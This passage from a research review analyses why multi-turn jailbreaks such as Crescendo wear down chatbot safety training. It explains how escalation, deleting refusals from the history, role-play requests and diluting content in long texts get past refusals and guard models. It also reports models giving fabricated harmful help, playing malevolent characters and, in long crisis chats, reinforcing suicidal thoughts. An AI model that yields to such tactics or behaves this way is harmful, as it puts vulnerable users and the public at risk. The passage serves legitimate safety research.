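Workers attacked a randomly chosen version without knowing which one it was. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation presumably continued from there. Showing two replies doubled the number of tries, which by itself makes success in a conversation more likely.

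The prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain one, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced toxicity on a fixed set of test sentences. They suspect that live attackers are harder to withstand than fixed tests. Rejection sampling produced the most robust model at every size, though often because its replies were evasive. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, and at 52 billion parameters RLHF matched rejection sampling.

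The trend for RLHF comes from an automatic score, which rates each conversation by its most harmful reply. The workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. The score is also not very independent, because the same kind of model supplied the rewards in training. Human judgement was noisy too. When three reviewers and the original attacker classed conversations as successes or failures, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, every version failed sometimes, and workers considered about 35% of all attacks successful.

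Ganguli and colleagues scored every reply but don't report whether replies got worse over a conversation. They print two conversations in which the opposite happened. In one, the rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question, then backed away as the requests got worse. In the other, the RLHF model kept helping for longer, with made-up information, before it refused. These two were hand-picked, so they can't show what usually happened. The published dataset has the full transcripts but only the lowest score for each, and Anthropic didn't release the scoring model, so anyone who wants the average score for each exchange would have to score the replies again.

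### Lowering the odds and raising them again

The case for continuity is that training makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, and the right context can make it common again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They mention the attacks on BlenderBot by Xu and colleagues and by Yu and Sagae alongside jailbreaks of ChatGPT as examples of the same brittleness.

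They treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Let α be the weight of the bad writer before any conversation, and let P₋(s) and P₊(s) be the probabilities that the bad and the good writer would produce the text s. Once the model has read s, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the bad writer continues = α/(1−α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that the bad writer is more likely to produce raises the odds. Suppose that each message multiplies them by 5. The table shows the odds and the corresponding probability for a barely trained chatbot that starts at 1 to 10 and a well-trained one that starts at 1 to 1,000:

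| Messages so far | Starting at 1 to 10 | Starting at 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 (9%) | 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 1 | 1 to 2 (33%) | 1 to 200 (0.5%) |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 (71%) | 1 to 40 (2.4%) |
| 3 | 12.5 to 1 (93%) | 1 to 8 (11%) |
| 4 | 62.5 to 1 (98%) | 1 to 1.6 (38%) |
| 5 | 312.5 to 1 (99.7%) | 3.1 to 1 (76%) |

The odds exceed 1:1 after two messages for the first chatbot and after five for the second. If training cuts the odds a hundredfold, the attacker needs only three more messages, because the length of text needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

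This effect comes from the dialogue history, because if the well-trained chatbot forgot each message before reading the next, five messages would produce a bad reply only about 2.5% of the time. The effect also shows how a chatbot could do very well on single-message tests and still fail in conversation.

The illustration ignores the chatbot's replies, which Wolf and colleagues include in a separate theorem. A refusal is something the good writer would produce, so it lowers the odds again, and the attacker needs more text to compensate. If each refusal divides the odds by 3, the well-trained chatbot passes even odds at the twelfth message. If each refusal divides them by 5 or more, the attack makes no progress. This fits the finding that Crescendo works better when it deletes refusals from the history.

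### How well the mixture fits

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, in both its plain and RLHF versions. They fine-tuned other copies to express an undesirable trait, such as hostility to immigration, then gave the target model a growing series of statements generated by those copies. The plain model began to express the same trait after one statement. The RLHF model still gave only acceptable responses after one statement, but it began to express the trait within a few more. A prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one statement.

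Wolf and colleagues also estimated that each statement had about five times as large an effect in the RLHF model. The estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so if a statement multiplied the plain model's odds by 5, it would multiply the RLHF model's by 5⁵, or 3,125. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour much rarer at the start but make each further statement more effective at bringing it out, though they offer this only as a conjecture. If it is right, the illustration makes the trained chatbot look too robust by giving both chatbots the same factor of 5.

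Formatting complicates this comparison. The statements that broke the RLHF model were separated by chat markers, so they looked like messages in a conversation. For another measurement, the researchers wanted the RLHF model to keep resisting, so they separated the statements with line breaks instead, and it did. The plain model gave way even with line breaks. Bad text alone was evidently not enough to overcome RLHF here, and the conversational format made a difference.

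The theorem assumes that the bad writer's text stays bad whatever the context and remains distinguishable from the good writer's as the conversation grows. If training removed the behaviour completely, α would be zero and no context could bring it back. The theorem also doesn't account for separate safety filters, and a short context window could end the attack before the odds favoured the bad writer.

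Crescendo fits the mixture rather poorly. Its questions are polite and often historical, so a well-behaved speaker could just as easily have asked them. By the formula, such messages multiply the odds by about 1 and should have no effect. The openly provocative messages of ToxicBot and the red LM fit much better. The theory can be made to fit Crescendo by dividing the model differently, for example into a writer who answers anything about the subject and one who doesn't. But if the division can change to suit each attack, the theory explains a success afterwards more easily than it predicts one.

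### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look at how a model represents a conversation internally. The model produces a long list of numbers for each token at every layer, and a classifier can learn which patterns in these numbers go with harmful text.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, did this for Crescendo, which some of them had invented. Their targets were Llama-3-8B and the version protected by RR, the defence that disrupts harmful replies. In automated tests, 64% of Crescendo conversations succeeded on the first and 54% on the second, so RR helped only a little. For the closer study they used five successful attacks, carried out by hand:

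1. They trained a classifier on the internal patterns of thousands of harmful and harmless replies to single messages. It labelled more than 99% of new examples correctly.
2. They kept the harmful last reply of each attack fixed, and fed it to the model with only the final exchange, then with the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation.
3. Each time, they counted how many tokens of that reply the classifier labelled as harmful.

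The share of harmful-looking tokens tended to fall as the researchers restored the conversation history, usually most sharply with the first added exchange. The share rose substantially when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content. Llama-3-8B thus tended to represent the same words as harmful after a direct request and as benign after a gradual conversation. In tests of another attack, *GRAF* (2025) reports a similar but slight effect, with harmful requests moving closer to harmless ones as the history grew.

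Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the model had written the earlier replies itself. They got nearly identical results when they put the whole conversation into a single user message. When they hid the earlier replies from the model, the last reply looked more harmful in some attacks and about as harmful as before in others, so the user's questions must sometimes account for most of the effect.

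Husieva and Alvarez found that in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as the conversations went on, especially in Crescendo and one other attack. This suggests that the models still detected the harm. The pattern associated with harm was only weakly related to the pattern that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for refusal.

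Both findings could be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the assistant's reply, using a classifier trained on single messages, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their clearest results from patterns learned on whole conversations. A gradual attack could look benign to a classifier trained on single messages and still differ from ordinary conversation. The second finding could also arise simply because later messages in an attack are more explicit. The classifier in the first study may have responded to some difference between its training examples and Crescendo other than harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

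*HARC* (2026) supports the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal directions for the two diverge most in the late layers. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence by suppressing refusal, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful.

This is the best evidence that Crescendo uses a new mechanism. The early attacks worked mainly by making hostility the expected response, whereas Crescendo seems to work by keeping the conversation from resembling the requests that the assistant learned to refuse.

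Other evidence favours continuity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal activity has drifted from its usual assistant character. In case studies, the activity drifted after single jailbreaks, during slow escalation, and in some conversations that went wrong without the user intending it. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting this drift, the model behaved less harmfully, which makes it more likely that the drift contributes to the behaviour. A shift from one character to another resembles what the mixture describes and how DPG turned hostile after a user accused it of being rude.

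Conversation history therefore affects both kinds of model, but probably through partly different mechanisms. None of these studies applied its measurements to DialoGPT or BlenderBot, so we can only guess how much the mechanisms overlap.

### Insults, instructions and obedience

Besides refusal training, the main target of attacks also changed, from offensive language to harmful instructions. An insult counts as a success once the chatbot writes it, but harmful instructions are useful only if they are correct. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers might not be able to judge whether instructions about weapons or drugs were correct. They also found that attempts to get advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. A model's resistance to one is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other, and the early experiments mostly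 measured offensive language.

The later targets are also much better at following instructions. According to Yu and Sagae, BlenderBot often changed the subject to ask simple questions, such as whether the user had a pet. An attacker who asks for more detail on the second item in a list needs a chatbot that keeps track of the list and stays on topic. BlenderBot's frequent changes of subject probably made it harder to steer toward any particular topic, harmful or harmless.

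Training a model to follow instructions can weaken its refusals. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character when asked and write the offensive things such a character might say. This weakness doesn't appear in the crowdworkers' published attacks. Training had taught the model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and the role-play request put those aims in conflict. DialoGPT had never learned to follow instructions, so a request like this was much less likely to work on it.

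### From 128 tokens to dozens of exchanges

Because of BlenderBot's 128-token limit, Yu and Sagae gave it only three earlier messages. Modern assistants can process very long conversations, which gives an attacker far more context to work with.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how much this matters on three open models. In each test, a second copy of the model played a persistent user with one harmful aim, either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. The classifier Llama Guard 4 judged every reply. The sixth-reply figures come from a complete search of branching conversations, with two replies and two follow-ups at every step, and the 51st-reply figures from 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request. The table gives the share of replies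 that the classifier called safe:

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Like the DPG results, these rates describe one point in the conversation, but here conversations ending early couldn't distort them. Most of the decline came within the first six exchanges, and the next 45 added less to it. A context window that holds dozens of exchanges evidently matters, but a gradual attack doesn't need most of it.

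Salmani and Lewis also checked whether their simulated user became harsher, as the red LM may have done with DPG, and found that its messages generally became milder. After 15 to 20 exchanges, the classifier labeled about half or more of them safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, probably because earlier requests and concessions stayed in the history. However, a short follow-up can look safe by itself and still be a request for something harmful, and the researchers didn't send the late messages without the history. They also used only two requests and one classifier.

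Length weakens safety filters as well. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that guard models, which screen text for harm, caught 76% of unsafe content surrounded by harmless text when the whole text was 250 tokens long, but only 25% when it was 32,000. When the researchers repeated the unsafe content throughout the long text, the models caught about 67%, so dilution was a bigger problem than length itself. This fits the dilution that Sheta and colleagues suspected in their tests of GradSafe.

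### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to break them. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It said the safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

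OpenAI gives no measurements in the statement, but it describes a change in how the model responds, not just more chances to fail. Clever wording can't explain the failure, because no attacker is searching for a weakness in such a conversation. In this respect, the conversation is closer to ordinary chat with the early chatbots than to Crescendo, although the failure involves a trained safeguard.

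*The Assistant Axis* includes similar cases. As the model drifted from its usual character, it reinforced delusions, encouraged isolation from other people or supported suicidal thoughts. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a test for such failures that uses simulated patients whose situations slowly escalate. The test checks for replies that promise certainty, take over the role of a professional, or encourage the patient to depend on the chatbot. Some of these replies can seem kind, and a filter built to catch insults or weapon instructions would probably miss them.

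Developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. By May 2026, the company had also trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs and to use short safety notes from previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after the change, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.
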